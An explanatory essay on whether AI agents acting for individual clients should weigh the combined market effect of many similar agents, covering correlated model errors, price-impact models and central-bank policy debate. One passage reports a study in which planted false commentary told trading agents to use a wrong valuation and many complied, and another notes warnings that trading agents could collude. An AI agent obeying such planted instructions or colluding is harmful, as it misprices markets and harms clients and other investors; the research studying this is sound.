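# Should AI agents acting for a principal account for their combined effect on markets and infrastructure?

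## What the question is and who could act on it

An AI agent is a program, usually running on a large language model, that takes actions for someone instead of only answering questions, such as placing orders, booking rooms, picking routes or downloading files. One agent has almost no effect on the exchange, road or website it uses, but many agents acting at the same moment can have a large effect, even if each one's behavior looks normal on its own. Should each agent take that combined effect into account when its job is to serve one client? The question draws on market economics, traffic engineering, the law of agency and decision theory, and central bankers have begun to ask it too.

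Suppose a saver keeps $20,000 in an exchange-traded fund, a basket of shares that itself trades like a share, and has told an agent to move the money somewhere safer if the fund runs into trouble. Bad news comes out, the price starts to fall, and the agent sells. In the same minute, about 200,000 agents working for other people receive the same news and sell too, though none has malfunctioned. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, raised the possibility that trading agents could confer and then move en masse into or out of an asset. The same news is enough to make them do so without conferring, especially if they are copies of one model and tend to react alike.

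The saver is the *principal*, the person or organisation for whom an agent acts. The *operator* is the firm that runs agents for many principals, here a broker. The *developer* is the company that trains the model on which the agents run. The *venue* is the shared system in which the agents act, which is an exchange in this case but could be a road network, a website or a power grid. A *fleet* is all the agents that run on the same model or the same rules, whoever their principals are, so one fleet can include agents from several operators. Its *aggregate footprint* is the combined effect of its actions on a venue and on everyone who uses it. An *external cost* is the part of an action's cost that falls on people other than the principal.

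### Three effects of one sale

People who worry about the impact of agents often confuse three different effects, which a made-up example can help distinguish. Suppose 200,000 agents each sell $20,000 of the fund, $4 billion in all, and this pushes the price down by 2%. For simplicity, assume that each sale lowers the price by the same small amount, that the orders arrive in random sequence, and that the price stays down for the rest of the day. One sale then lowers the price by one ten-millionth, or a fifth of a cent on a $20,000 holding.

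Take the saver's own result. The agent's own sale costs the saver next to nothing. The crowd costs the saver $200 on average, because a seller in the middle of the queue gets a price 1% lower. An agent that anticipates this might set a minimum price, or sell in pieces, or wait for a rebound. All of that is ordinary good service. A competent human broker does the same, and the crowd enters the calculation much as the weather enters a pilot's. (Good service of this kind does not necessarily calm anything. If a wave of selling is on its way, the best move for one client may be to sell in the first second, and 200,000 agents that all work this out produce a faster wave.)

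Each sale also lowers the price by a fifth of a cent for the fleet's other clients behind it in the queue. On average there are 100,000 of them, so together they lose about $200, which is the same amount that other clients' sales cost the saver. Because the harm is equal in both directions, all the clients could gain from a rule that slows everybody down. If spreading the sales over the day halved the fall in price, each client would come out $100 ahead on average, less whatever the delay cost. Any one client could do better still by jumping the queue while the rest kept to the rule, so somebody has to enforce it. Over time, though, each client would get something in return for waiting, at least as long as the same clients weren't always at the front.

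Suppose outsiders, such as a pension fund that owes payments and a trader whose lender wants cash back, have to sell $2 billion of the same holdings that afternoon. The wave costs them $40 million. One agent's share of that is again about $200, but this time the saver gets nothing back for sparing them the loss. Not all of the $40 million is a loss to society, because whoever buys at the lower price gains what the sellers lose. The damage is more serious when the low price forces further sales, or when buyers withdraw and the market stops working.

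By the definition above, the cost to fellow clients and the cost to outsiders are both external costs, but they differ in what the principal gives up when its agent shows restraint. Slowing down to the pace that suits all the fleet's clients benefits those clients. Slowing down further for the sake of the pension fund doesn't, and the principal has to give something up only for that further restraint. A good deal of restraint can therefore be justified without appealing to the public interest.

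### Who can see what

Restraint can sit in four places: in the agent, with the operator, with the developer or at the venue. They have very different information.

An agent has much more information about its client than about anyone else in the market. It has the client's instruction and account, public prices and the news, and perhaps the fact that the client needs the money for a house next week. It normally has no count of how many copies of the same model are acting. A falling price is evidence of selling, but it does not show whether the sellers are copies or a few hedge funds, and by the time the price has moved, the wave of selling is already under way.

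An operator can add up its own clients' orders before it sends them, so it is well placed to protect clients from the effects of one another's orders. Current controls mostly protect customers individually. Robinhood (2026), an American retail broker that now offers trading agents inside its app, confines each agent to the money in a separate account and by default asks the customer to approve each trade. Roberts reported that customers can also cap how much the agent trades at a time. These protections are sensible, but none of them limits the total across customers. Robinhood also cannot see agents at eToro, Public or Coinbase, which let users connect their own.

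Operators may not know their models very well either. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays the Financial Times, outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that firms in the survey consider most important. Only 24% of the firms claimed a deep understanding of those systems, and 81% rely mainly on the supplier's own assurances.

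Much therefore depends on the developer. In a demonstration Roberts watched, the customer could choose among three models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, for a service aimed at roughly 29 million customers. A developer can change how every copy of its model behaves, at every operator at once, before any order is placed. It may process the requests sent to its model, but it has no record of which trades went through or at what price. When a firm runs a downloadable model on its own machines, the developer doesn't have the requests either.

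The venue receives every order, so it can measure the total load and slow or stop trading. It generally can't tell which model generated an order or why the client is selling, so a trading halt treats a saver who needs cash tomorrow the same as one who could wait a month.

Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee have written to the head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission about the responsibilities of brokers, the integrity of markets and the accountability of AI developers, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*. Those topics cover the operator, the venue and the developer, but not the agent's own decision rule. Gong (2026) gives a reason for that emphasis in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, arguing that the effect on the financial system depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how institutions distribute, connect and govern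 them. Gong offers this as a theoretical framework and does not claim to have validated it.

### How far delegation has gone

Many professional finance firms use AI agents, but few give them much discretion. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports on a survey of British firms. According to 凤凰网, 80% of the firms had deployed AI agents, 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than a tenth expected agents to execute trades within the next year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater all forbid AI to decide trades by itself. Only about 100 firms completed the whole survey, and they were describing themselves, so the percentages may be imprecise, but the gap between 80% and 2% is too wide for that to matter much.

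Surveys from elsewhere fit the same pattern. *An eye on AI in financial services*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, summarises a global survey in which over half of financial firms were experimenting with agents and around 21% had moved past the pilot stage. Institutional traders interviewed for *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) expected the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while. The traders have an obvious interest in that forecast, but it agrees with what their employers report.

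Retail trading has moved faster. By late September 2026, Robinhood's customers had opened over 150,000 agentic accounts, not far short of the 200,000 in the example above. Agents were using the company's tools almost 30 million times a day, or about 200 times per account. Roberts described these as transactions, but Robinhood's figure counts tool uses, which would include looking things up as well as trading, so it is a better measure of server load than of pressure on prices.

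Agents still manage little money. In 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the company's October earnings call, chief executive Vlad Tenev said agentic accounts held over $250 million. That was about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion on the whole platform, and a sixteenth of the $4 billion in the example. If all the agents sold a large index fund at once, hardly anyone would notice, but people would notice if they all sold shares in a thinly traded small company.

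Two features could quickly lead more customers' agents to trade at the same time. Manual approval staggers orders because people answer their phones at different times, but customers can switch it off. Robinhood has also announced "Loops", standing instructions that an agent repeats around the clock. In its example, a Loop checks the market every morning and trades when certain conditions hold. If many customers set up similar Loops, their agents would trade under similar conditions at similar times.

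The best recent official account of agents in payments and shopping is *Agents of change* (2026), a speech by Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, at a European Central Bank forum in Sintra on 30 June. Breeden said that consumers and merchants have so far used agents mainly for recommendations, and that a human still makes the purchase. Technology firms, payment systems and merchants are working to automate the purchase as well.

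Coding agents already carry out long chains of actions, and the chains are getting longer. Breeden cited measurements in which the length of software tasks the latest models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months in 2024. Coding agents can also be used for trading. Tenev told investors that before Robinhood built agents into its app, customers had to go through outside tools such as Claude Code and Codex, which are both coding agents.

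UK financial regulators are considering the combined effects of AI agents. The FCA's *The Mills Review* expects that consumers will soon have agents acting for them, and that as they delegate more, the risk will shift from harm within single firms towards harm across the system. In November the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) cited recent incidents as evidence of how hard it is to control individual agents and the interactions among many of them. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank's Financial Policy Committee looked specifically at agents in different institutions responding to similar information. Jonathan Hall, a member of that committee, warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, meaning the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading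 agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

### Breeden's question

Breeden put the policy question most directly in the Sintra speech, which listed remedies that simulations of agent-run markets could explore. These simulations include Project Logos, a joint experiment with other central banking bodies. One remedy was market-wide guardrails comparable to circuit breakers and kill switches, which would restrain agents at the trading venue. Another was "whether agents' objective functions could incorporate public policy objectives". An objective function is what an agent's design or instructions make it maximise, such as the client's return after costs, so Breeden was asking whether agents could also be made to pursue goals other than the client's.

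*Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, a Reuters report by Phoebe Seers, treated the speech as a possible change of course after the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. That seems a fair reading. Breeden said that the people who wrote those rules did not have autonomous agents in mind, and doubted that a human could realistically check every action. On objective functions, though, the speech commits the Bank only to looking into them.

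Breeden warned that agents could amplify volatility, especially if their objectives drift from their original goals or from public policy objectives, and presented both kinds of drift as forms of misalignment. In the case of the falling fund, the saver's agent conflicts with public policy objectives without drifting from its original goal. It does exactly what the saver asked, and the wave of selling happens anyway. Making agents more faithful to their clients would not help here and might make the selling faster.

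Giving such an agent a public objective could mean making it obey a fixed limit set by somebody else, for instance on how much it sells in an hour. A more ambitious agent would weigh the pension fund's losses against the saver's. It would then have to estimate the fleet's combined effect, which it normally can't observe, and spend the saver's money to protect strangers.

Either way, the number of agents with the objective matters a great deal. In the $4 billion example, if one operator with a tenth of the agents makes them wait until the others have finished selling, its clients lose about $380 each instead of $200. The pension fund that sells in the afternoon saves nothing, because the same $4 billion has reached the market by then. To help the fund, the waiting agents would have to sell less that day or sell after the fund does, and their clients would bear the risk of a further fall in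 the meantime.

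## Why copies of a model act alike

In the falling-fund example, 200,000 agents sold in the same minute without conferring. How easily that can happen depends on the correlation between their actions, which measures how well one agent's action predicts another's. At a correlation of 0 it is no help in predicting the other, and at 1 the two always move together. A fleet can be dangerous at a correlation far below 1, because the agents' individual quirks cancel out in a large fleet, leaving the tendencies they share.

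### Where the likeness comes from

Copies of one model have the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to any input. Two copies that receive the same input assign the same probability to each possible answer. They may still answer differently, because the software usually picks each word partly at random. Across many agents, this randomness affects which clients sell but barely changes how many. If a piece of bad news makes the model sell four times out of five, about 160,000 out of 200,000 agents will sell.

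Operators may remove some of that randomness without meaning to. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested whether one model's errors on different questions tend to occur together. They did when all the questions in a run shared a random seed (the number that starts the random choices) or the same worked examples in the prompt, but not when each answer was an independent draw. An operator that runs every client's agent from one seed and one prompt template could link its clients' trades in the same way.

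Models with different weights also resemble one another, probably because developers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Two models choosing randomly among three wrong options would agree a third of the time, but one pair of related Meta models agreed 97% of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that erred picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. Tests like these can't show whether models agree because of shared training or because a question has one tempting wrong answer. The resemblance also doesn't extend to every task. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), shopping agents built on models from three developers produced very different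 market shares for the same products.

The operator supplies the prompts and tools, and may give every client's agent the same instructions, data sources and order types. Rewording the instructions seems to do little to make the agents act less alike. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to judge product labels for online shops. The errors of these combinations had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, and changing the prompt made the judgments independent to a lesser degree than changing the model family did.

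Agents that share a news feed can act alike even if they run on different models. *Fin-Bias* (2026) asked models to rate investments after reading analysts' reports, and nearly all of them moved closer to the analyst's rating when the report included it. If thousands of agents read the same report, a mistake in the analyst's rating could push most of them in the same wrong direction.

A shared trigger, such as the same clock time or price condition in many customers' Robinhood Loops, makes agents act at the same time even if their models and news differ. That alone can cause trouble for a website, because every request adds to the load. On an exchange, simultaneous buy and sell orders can offset each other, so a shared trigger does the most damage when something else has already led most of the agents to buy or most of them to sell. Similar accounts can also make agents act together, because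 clients who start with similar holdings run out of cash at similar times.

These causes need different remedies. With a second model supplier, the agents no longer all share the same weights, but they still read the same news feed and act on the same schedule. Staggering the schedule spreads out their orders but doesn't change what they try to buy or sell.

### Why a bigger crowd does not average it out

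Let each of N agents take an action, such as the amount it buys, with sales counting as negative. Suppose that each action varies from one situation to the next with variance σ², and that any two actions have correlation ρ, so their covariance is ρσ². The variance of the average action is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by N². There are N variances, one per agent, and N(N−1) covariances, one per ordered pair:

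Variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N−1)ρσ²] / N² = (1−ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The term (1−ρ)σ²/N reflects the agents' individual differences and shrinks towards zero as the number of agents grows. The term ρσ² does not depend on N, so adding agents cannot bring the total below it.

The same result gives the *effective number of independent agents*, the number of unrelated decision-makers whose average would vary as much as the fleet's average does. The average of M unrelated agents has variance σ²/M. Setting that equal to the expression above and solving for M gives:

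Effective number = N / [1 + (N−1)ρ]

Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) credits this formula to the statistician Leslie Kish, and *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives it for yes-or-no choices. The results below use ρ = 0.3 and σ² = 1.

| Agents (N) | (1−ρ)σ²/N | ρσ² | Variance of the average | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.3 | 0.37 | 2.703 |
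| 1,000 | 0.0007 | 0.3 | 0.3007 | 3.326 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000007 | 0.3 | 0.3000007 | 3.333 |

Going from ten agents to a million adds less than one effective agent. The ceiling is 1/ρ, here three and a third.

Suppose each of the 200,000 agents either buys or sells $20,000 of the fund, with even odds. If they act independently, purchases and sales nearly cancel, and the typical imbalance (one standard deviation) is about $9 million. If the correlation between any two agents' choices is 0.3, the typical imbalance is about $2.2 billion. Even at a correlation of 0.01 it is about $400 million, although two agents then make the same choice 50.5% of the time instead of 50%, a difference nobody would notice by watching one pair.

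Measured correlations between models are much higher than 0.01. Kohli had nine models from seven developers judge 1,000 pairs of sentences and compared their answers with those of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the pairs, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

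Adding suppliers helps only a little. With *SynthAVE*'s correlations, a very large fleet on one model family would be equivalent to 1.9 independent agents. An even split between two families would raise that to 2.3, and ten families to 2.8. These figures describe errors of judgment, though, and trades might be more or less alike. Correlation is also hard to measure usefully in a live fleet because it can change with circumstances, and an average over quiet days may be a poor guide to a panic.

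### Better models may be more alike

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on trading. It splits each trade into two parts. The corrective part responds to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, so it pushes the price towards that value. The remainder is everything else, such as reactions to recent trends or analysts' opinions. Unrelated remainders cancel out across many traders, but if they are correlated, the floor applies.

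The researchers put 64 trading scenarios to seven models, varying the gap, recent momentum, volatility and analysts' views, and averaged five answers per model in each scenario. (Their list of models actually has eight entries: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 nano, GPT-5.4 nano, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 4 Scout. Most are small models, and newer and stronger ones now exist.)

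Across the 21 pairs formed from seven models, the better a pair scored on general tests of ability, the more closely their remainders matched. Ability and a shared developer together explained 58% of the variation between pairs when ability was measured by MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and just under half when it was measured by a rating based on users' votes. Almost all of the explained variation came from ability, and a shared developer made no significant difference. The floor was 0.010, compared with a variance of 0.021 for a single model. This implies an average correlation of about 0.48, which limits the group to roughly two effective agents, however many models are added.

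The evidence seems stronger for the floor than for the link with ability. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one weak and erratic model could produce much of that link. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* supports the link, but it did find a developer effect, which could easily go undetected in so few pairs. Averaging five answers also makes the models look more alike, because it removes randomness that real trades would contain. But every pair consisted of two different models, and copies of one model should match more closely.

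Ross and colleagues then built a simulated market for a single asset. Its true value started at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 after two thirds. One model at a time traded alongside "noise traders", which buy and sell at random. For all three models tested, the price stayed closer to the true value when model traders made up a larger share of the market. With no noise traders, the average error was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models that traded more aggressively on a given gap between price and true value had smaller errors.

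So similar traders improved the price, because most of what they had in common was correct. The set-up made that easier by giving every agent an estimate of the true value, which real traders don't get. The price also responded to the average order rather than the total, so adding more traders did not increase their combined effect. Even then, the researchers called the outcome mixed, because the market became less stable at its worst moments.

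The result reversed when every agent read the same false commentary. In each round, eight messages claimed that the estimate of value was 25–30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower one. As the share of model traders rose, pricing errors grew to five to seven times the level in a market with only noise traders. Every order had pushed the price towards the true value when the commentary was neutral, but with the false commentary only 68% of orders did so for the Gemini model, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet, which is below the 50% expected by chance.

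Some of this behavior comes from agents following planted instructions, and ordinary bad news doesn't usually tell its readers how to trade. But real agents do read text written by strangers. The researchers' framework implies that using models from different suppliers would offer little protection here, because it removes only the similarity that comes from a shared model family. They did not test this in a market with mixed models.

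### Following others and resembling them

A Federal Reserve experiment seems to show the opposite. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated a 2009 study by Cipriani and Guarino, in which 32 finance professionals in London traded an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader received a private signal that was right 70% of the time and could also see the earlier trades. In this study, *herding* means ignoring one's own signal to follow the majority.

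Hansen and Lee replaced the people with four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. In the version where following the crowd never pays, the models bought on good signals and sold on bad ones in 61% of decisions, against 46% for the professionals. They made the same trade whatever their signal in 9% of decisions, against 19%, and in those cases they always went against the crowd. In a version where following sometimes pays, they acted on their signals 97% of the time, against 51%. They never herded, although it would have been the better choice in more than a third of decisions. (When the prompt pointed out those moments, they herded in 47% of decisions.)

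Yet the models' reasoning was very similar, and this didn't depend on any agent following another. In nearly two thirds of decisions, they ignored the earlier trades and valued the asset at 70 after a good signal or 30 after a bad one. In one round, when the price was 30, every Claude 3.5 agent declined to trade after a bad signal because the price equaled its valuation. When the researchers made red the good signal and green the bad one, every Claude 3.5 decision was backwards.

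Agents can act alike because they follow what others do, or because they are similar and react in the same way to the same thing. Hiding other people's trades would prevent following, but similar agents would still act alike because they don't need to see what the others are doing.

Hansen and Lee's experiment could hardly detect the danger of agents acting alike, because it gave each trader a separate signal. Two agents that follow separate signals agree only 58% of the time, and the majority of a thousand such agents would almost never be wrong. If all thousand follow one shared signal, they always agree, and 30% of the time they are all wrong. A fleet with one news feed is much closer to the shared-signal case. Hansen and Lee set aside the problem of shared models, and in a revised draft (2026) they warn that using AI to interpret information could make traders' signals more alike.

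It also isn't settled that models follow the crowd less than people do. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), Hashemi, Ji and colleagues had populations of 13 models recommend unfamiliar songs. When agents could see how often earlier agents had recommended each song, their choices moved about nine times as far from independent judgment as people's had in a similar study. When the list also ranked songs by popularity, they moved about four times as far as people's. The comparison is rough because the people had different songs and a different task. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) found that herding in an earlier test shrank or vanished once agents had to learn others' views from a discussion instead of a tally. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, found no study that measured herding among agents in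 live trading.

Whether agents act alike seems to depend largely on how strong each agent's own information is and how clearly it can see what the others are doing. Ability also matters, since Hashemi and colleagues found that more capable models followed the crowd less, while Ross and colleagues found that more capable models resembled one another more. If both results hold up, shared mistakes will become a bigger problem as models improve, even though copying will become a smaller one.

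### When likeness helps and when it harms

Acting alike can do harm even when nobody receives false information. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) consider two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms pick in random order. If both use the algorithm, the second to pick gets the runner-up on a list whose errors have already affected the first, whereas a separate evaluator would have given it an independent opinion.

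"Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare" proves that, under mild conditions on the errors in ranking candidates, there is always some algorithm that each firm does best to use whatever its rival does, even though both would hire better people if neither used it. The proof begins with an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it does equally well with the algorithm or its own evaluator. A firm using its own evaluator does better if its rival also uses one, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. Both firms therefore do better with evaluators than with the algorithm. If the algorithm is made slightly more accurate, this remains true, but each firm now gains by using the algorithm. Operators choosing a model for their agents could be in the same position, with each gaining by using a shared model even though all would do better if none used it.

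The loss has a limit, at least in hiring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) extends the model to any number of firms and sources of advice. It proves that the best possible total is at most twice what the firms get when each chooses for itself. This assumes that every source is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. The loss can grow without limit if there is no limit on how far sources can violate that condition, and the false commentary in Ross and colleagues' market was misleading in this way. The hiring model also has no prices, so it can't describe a sale that forces further sales.

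Acting alike does the most direct harm when agents are rewarded for differing from the crowd, as drivers are when they choose between two roads. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) reports a small pilot in which 11 agents scored by picking the less popular of two sides. A single copy of the stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored slightly higher than agents running a weaker model, but when its copies made up 55% of the players, they scored lower.

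Similar behavior helps when the information the agents share is right and each agent does less as the job gets done. The traders in the simulated market met both conditions as long as the commentary was neutral. They bought when the price was below the true value and stopped when it got there, so having more of them corrected the price faster. The saver's agent is instructed to sell if the fund runs into trouble, and it has no estimate of what the fund is worth. Even if the bad news is true, 200,000 agents with that instruction will go on selling after the price has fallen far enough to reflect it. The same model could power both kinds of trader, so a developer can't tell from the model alone whether its copies will stabilize or destabilize a market, which also depends on the instructions that operators and clients add.

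## How orders move prices, alone and in a crowd

When thousands of agents sell for the same reason, the cost to their clients depends on *market impact*, the change in price that an order causes. An agent that considers only its own order will badly underestimate how much the other agents' selling costs its client. But correcting the estimate may not help, because an agent that expects the others to sell has a reason to sell first.

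### Why an order moves the price

An exchange keeps a list of offers to buy, each with a price and a quantity. A seller in a hurry takes the highest offers first and, when those run out, has to accept lower ones. New buyers usually replace the offers that were taken, but if more sellers arrive first, the price keeps falling.

Selling also changes what other people think the asset is worth, since the seller may know something they don't. The economist Albert Kyle put this into a model in 1985. One trader knows what the asset is worth, others trade at random, and dealers see only the total. If the dealers set the price at their best guess of the value, it moves in proportion to Q, the net amount that everyone buys (negative for sales):

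Price change = kQ

The slope k is the standard deviation of the asset's value divided by twice the standard deviation of the random trading. An order therefore moves the price more when the asset's value is more uncertain, because an insider then has more to know, and less when there is more random trading to hide the insider's orders.

The saver's agent has no inside knowledge, but buyers can't see that. If 200,000 copies of a model read the same story and sell, buyers may mistake one judgment for 200,000 separate ones and lower their offers too far. Most selling seems to happen without inside knowledge. *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) cites direct estimates that informed trades are a minority. *What the Tokyo data cornucopia reveals about market impact* points out that noise and bias enter prices in the same way as private information.

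### The square-root law

Kyle's formula is linear, like the $4 billion example, in which every sale lowered the price by the same amount. Measurements of large orders show a different pattern. Institutions usually split a large order into many small ones and execute them over hours or days, and researchers call the whole series a *metaorder*. Its impact is roughly

Impact = Yσ√(Q/V)

where σ is the asset's daily volatility (the typical size of a day's price change), Q is the size of the metaorder, V is the volume that the whole market trades in a day, and Y is a constant near 1. Q/V is the order's *participation rate*, its share of the volume traded in the period. An order four times as large moves the price only twice as far. The price follows the same curve while the order is under way, so half of the fall comes in the first quarter of the selling.

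Sato and Kanazawa (2024) ran the best test so far in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, using records of every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. They treated a run of buy or sell orders from one trader as a metaorder and estimated the power of its size, Q, to which impact is proportional. That power is 0.5 if the square-root law is right. Across 2,299 stock records (counting a stock twice if it appeared both before and after a change of trading system), the average was 0.489. The estimates varied by 0.071 around that average, and simulated data with a true power of exactly 0.5 varied by 0.062, so chance could explain nearly all the differences between stocks. The average across 1,293 individual traders was 0.493.

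Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, also found that a square-root curve fitted 178 days of trading in one stock, Apple, much better than a straight line. This test is weaker because the data were anonymous and Vasaikar had to guess which trades belonged to the same metaorder.

Nobody has settled why the law holds. Sato and Kanazawa rejected two well-known theories that tie the power to the distribution of traders' order sizes, because the two were unrelated in Tokyo. *Diffusive in plain sight* (2026) derives the law from the random movement of prices. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (2026) objects that the derivation assumes an order's average effect is about as large as the random variation around it, and doesn't explain why buying should push the price up instead of down. For estimating costs, the measured regularity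 matters more than its explanation, as long as the orders resemble those in the data.

### A thousand copies of one order

Suppose a share has a daily volatility of 2%, Y is 1, and $200 million of it trades each day. If an agent sells $20,000 of the share, or 0.01% of the daily volume, the formula gives a price impact of 2% × √0.0001 = 0.02%, or 2 basis points (hundredths of a percent). If 1,000 copies of the agent place the same order together, they sell 10% of the daily volume, and the impact is 2% × √0.1 ≈ 0.63%, or 63 basis points.

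An agent that puts only its own order into the formula underestimates the impact its client faces by a factor of √1,000, or about 32. The average seller loses about two thirds of the final fall, because the price drops as the orders go through. The agent therefore estimates a loss of $2.67, but its client loses about $84. Changing Y changes these amounts but not their ratio. Sato and Kanazawa found an average Y in Tokyo of 0.84 when measured by stock and 1.5 by trader, while Vasaikar estimated 0.34 for Apple after correcting for bias. With those values, the thousand orders would move the price by 21 to 95 basis points.

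The agent also overestimates its own influence. If it stayed out, the other 999 would still push the price down almost as far. The fall would shrink by about 0.03 basis points, not the 2 the agent would expect, saving the other clients about $42 in total. In the linear $4 billion example, each client lost as much to the crowd as its own sale cost the crowd. Under the square-root law, it loses twice as much to the crowd as its sale costs them, because each additional sale moves the price less than the one before.

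This calculation adds up the orders before taking the square root. Adding up a separate 2 basis point fall for each order would instead give an absurd 20% fall. In *Co-impact*, Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues (2018) tested the two methods on 7.7 million metaorders from American institutions between 2007 and 2010. They fitted a formula that covers both methods and everything in between, and the best fit was very close to the square root of the net total. *Order flow and price formation* (2021) explains that trading is anonymous, so other traders can't tell one fund's order from another's. The price moves by the same amount whether one fund sells $20 million or a thousand savers sell $20,000 each.

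Because the price depends only on the net total of orders, it also depends on the correlation between agents' choices. Raising that correlation from 0 to 0.3 made the typical imbalance among 200,000 agents about 245 times as large. Under the square-root law, the resulting price move is about 16 times as large, provided the market is big enough for the law to apply to both imbalances.

Bucci and colleagues' formula describes averages. It explained only about 0.35% of the variation in daily price moves, partly because the data covered about 5% of trading, so it can't predict how a crowd will move the price on a particular day. The law also fitted well only for orders between roughly 0.1% and 10% of daily volume. Below 0.01%, measured impact stopped shrinking with order size, because investors' orders tended to go in the same direction on the same day. The measured impact of a very small order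 was therefore about equal to the effect of the other orders.

The single $20,000 order is at that lower edge. The formula gives an impact of 2 basis points, assuming the order is alone. An agent that learned from its own past trades would estimate a higher number, since those trades took place in crowds too, but that estimate would still be too low on a day when the crowd was unusually large.

### How fast to sell

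Part of the fall usually reverses once the selling stops. *Episodic Liquidity Crises*, by Carlin, Lobo and Viswanathan, cites measurements of large block trades on the New York Stock Exchange, which moved the price by about 12 basis points on average. A little over 5 of those basis points had reversed by the twentieth trade afterwards.

Sellers have a reason to go slowly because prices recover as buyers absorb the selling. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulates 1,000 AI agents that manage people's savings in a market where price impact depends on the square root of the backlog, the selling that buyers have not yet absorbed. Suppose buyers absorb half of the backlog each day. If the agents sell 10% of a day's volume at once, the price falls by 63 basis points. If they sell 2% a day for five days, the backlog never exceeds 3.9% of a day's volume, and the price is never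 down by more than 39 basis points.

Waiting has a danger of its own, because the price may fall for unrelated reasons while the seller still holds the asset. Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, worked out the best compromise for one trader who has to sell X shares by time T. Each share sold lowers the price permanently by γ. Selling at a speed of v shares a day also means accepting ηv less per share, but only while the selling lasts. The trader chooses the schedule that minimizes

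E + λV

where E is the expected cost, V is the variance of the cost, and λ is the extra expected cost that the trader will accept to remove one unit of variance. The number of shares left at time t is then

x(t) = X · sinh[κ(T − t)] / sinh(κT), with κ = √(λσ²/η)

Here sinh z is the hyperbolic sine, (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/2, and σ is the volatility in dollars per share. A trader who doesn't mind risk has a λ of 0 and sells at an even pace, which is cheapest on average. Greater dislike of risk or higher volatility raises κ and moves the sales earlier, while a higher η spreads them out. When κT is 2, for example, the trader has 32% of the shares left halfway through the selling period instead of 50%. Compared with an even pace, this adds 19% to the cost of temporary impact and cuts the variance by a third.

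Neither the order size X nor the permanent effect γ appears in κ. X drops out because impact is linear in this model, an assumption Almgren and Chriss admit is doubtful for very large orders. So 1,000 copies with the same deadline and the same dislike of risk follow the same timetable, whatever the size of their orders, and if volatility doubles, κ doubles for all of them. γ drops out because a lone seller pays γX²/2 however fast it sells, which is no longer true when others are selling too.

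### Planning around the crowd

Almgren and Chriss treat everybody else's trading as random noise. Cardaliaguet and Lehalle (2016), in *Mean Field Game of Controls and An Application To Trade Crowding*, replace part of the noise with a very large number of traders who all face the same kind of problem. Each has something to buy or sell by a deadline, and the price drifts in proportion to everyone's net trading speed. A trader forecasts that speed and chooses the best schedule in response. In equilibrium the forecasts are correct, and nobody gains by changing schedule alone. (A *mean-field game* is a game like this one, in which each of very many small players responds to the combined behavior of the rest.)

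One part of a trader's best trading speed depends on how much the trader still has to sell, and the other follows what the crowd is doing. Someone who has to sell while others are selling should sell with them, though not at full speed, and someone who has to buy can take longer because the price will fall. A trader with almost nothing to sell may profit by selling with the crowd and buying back later.

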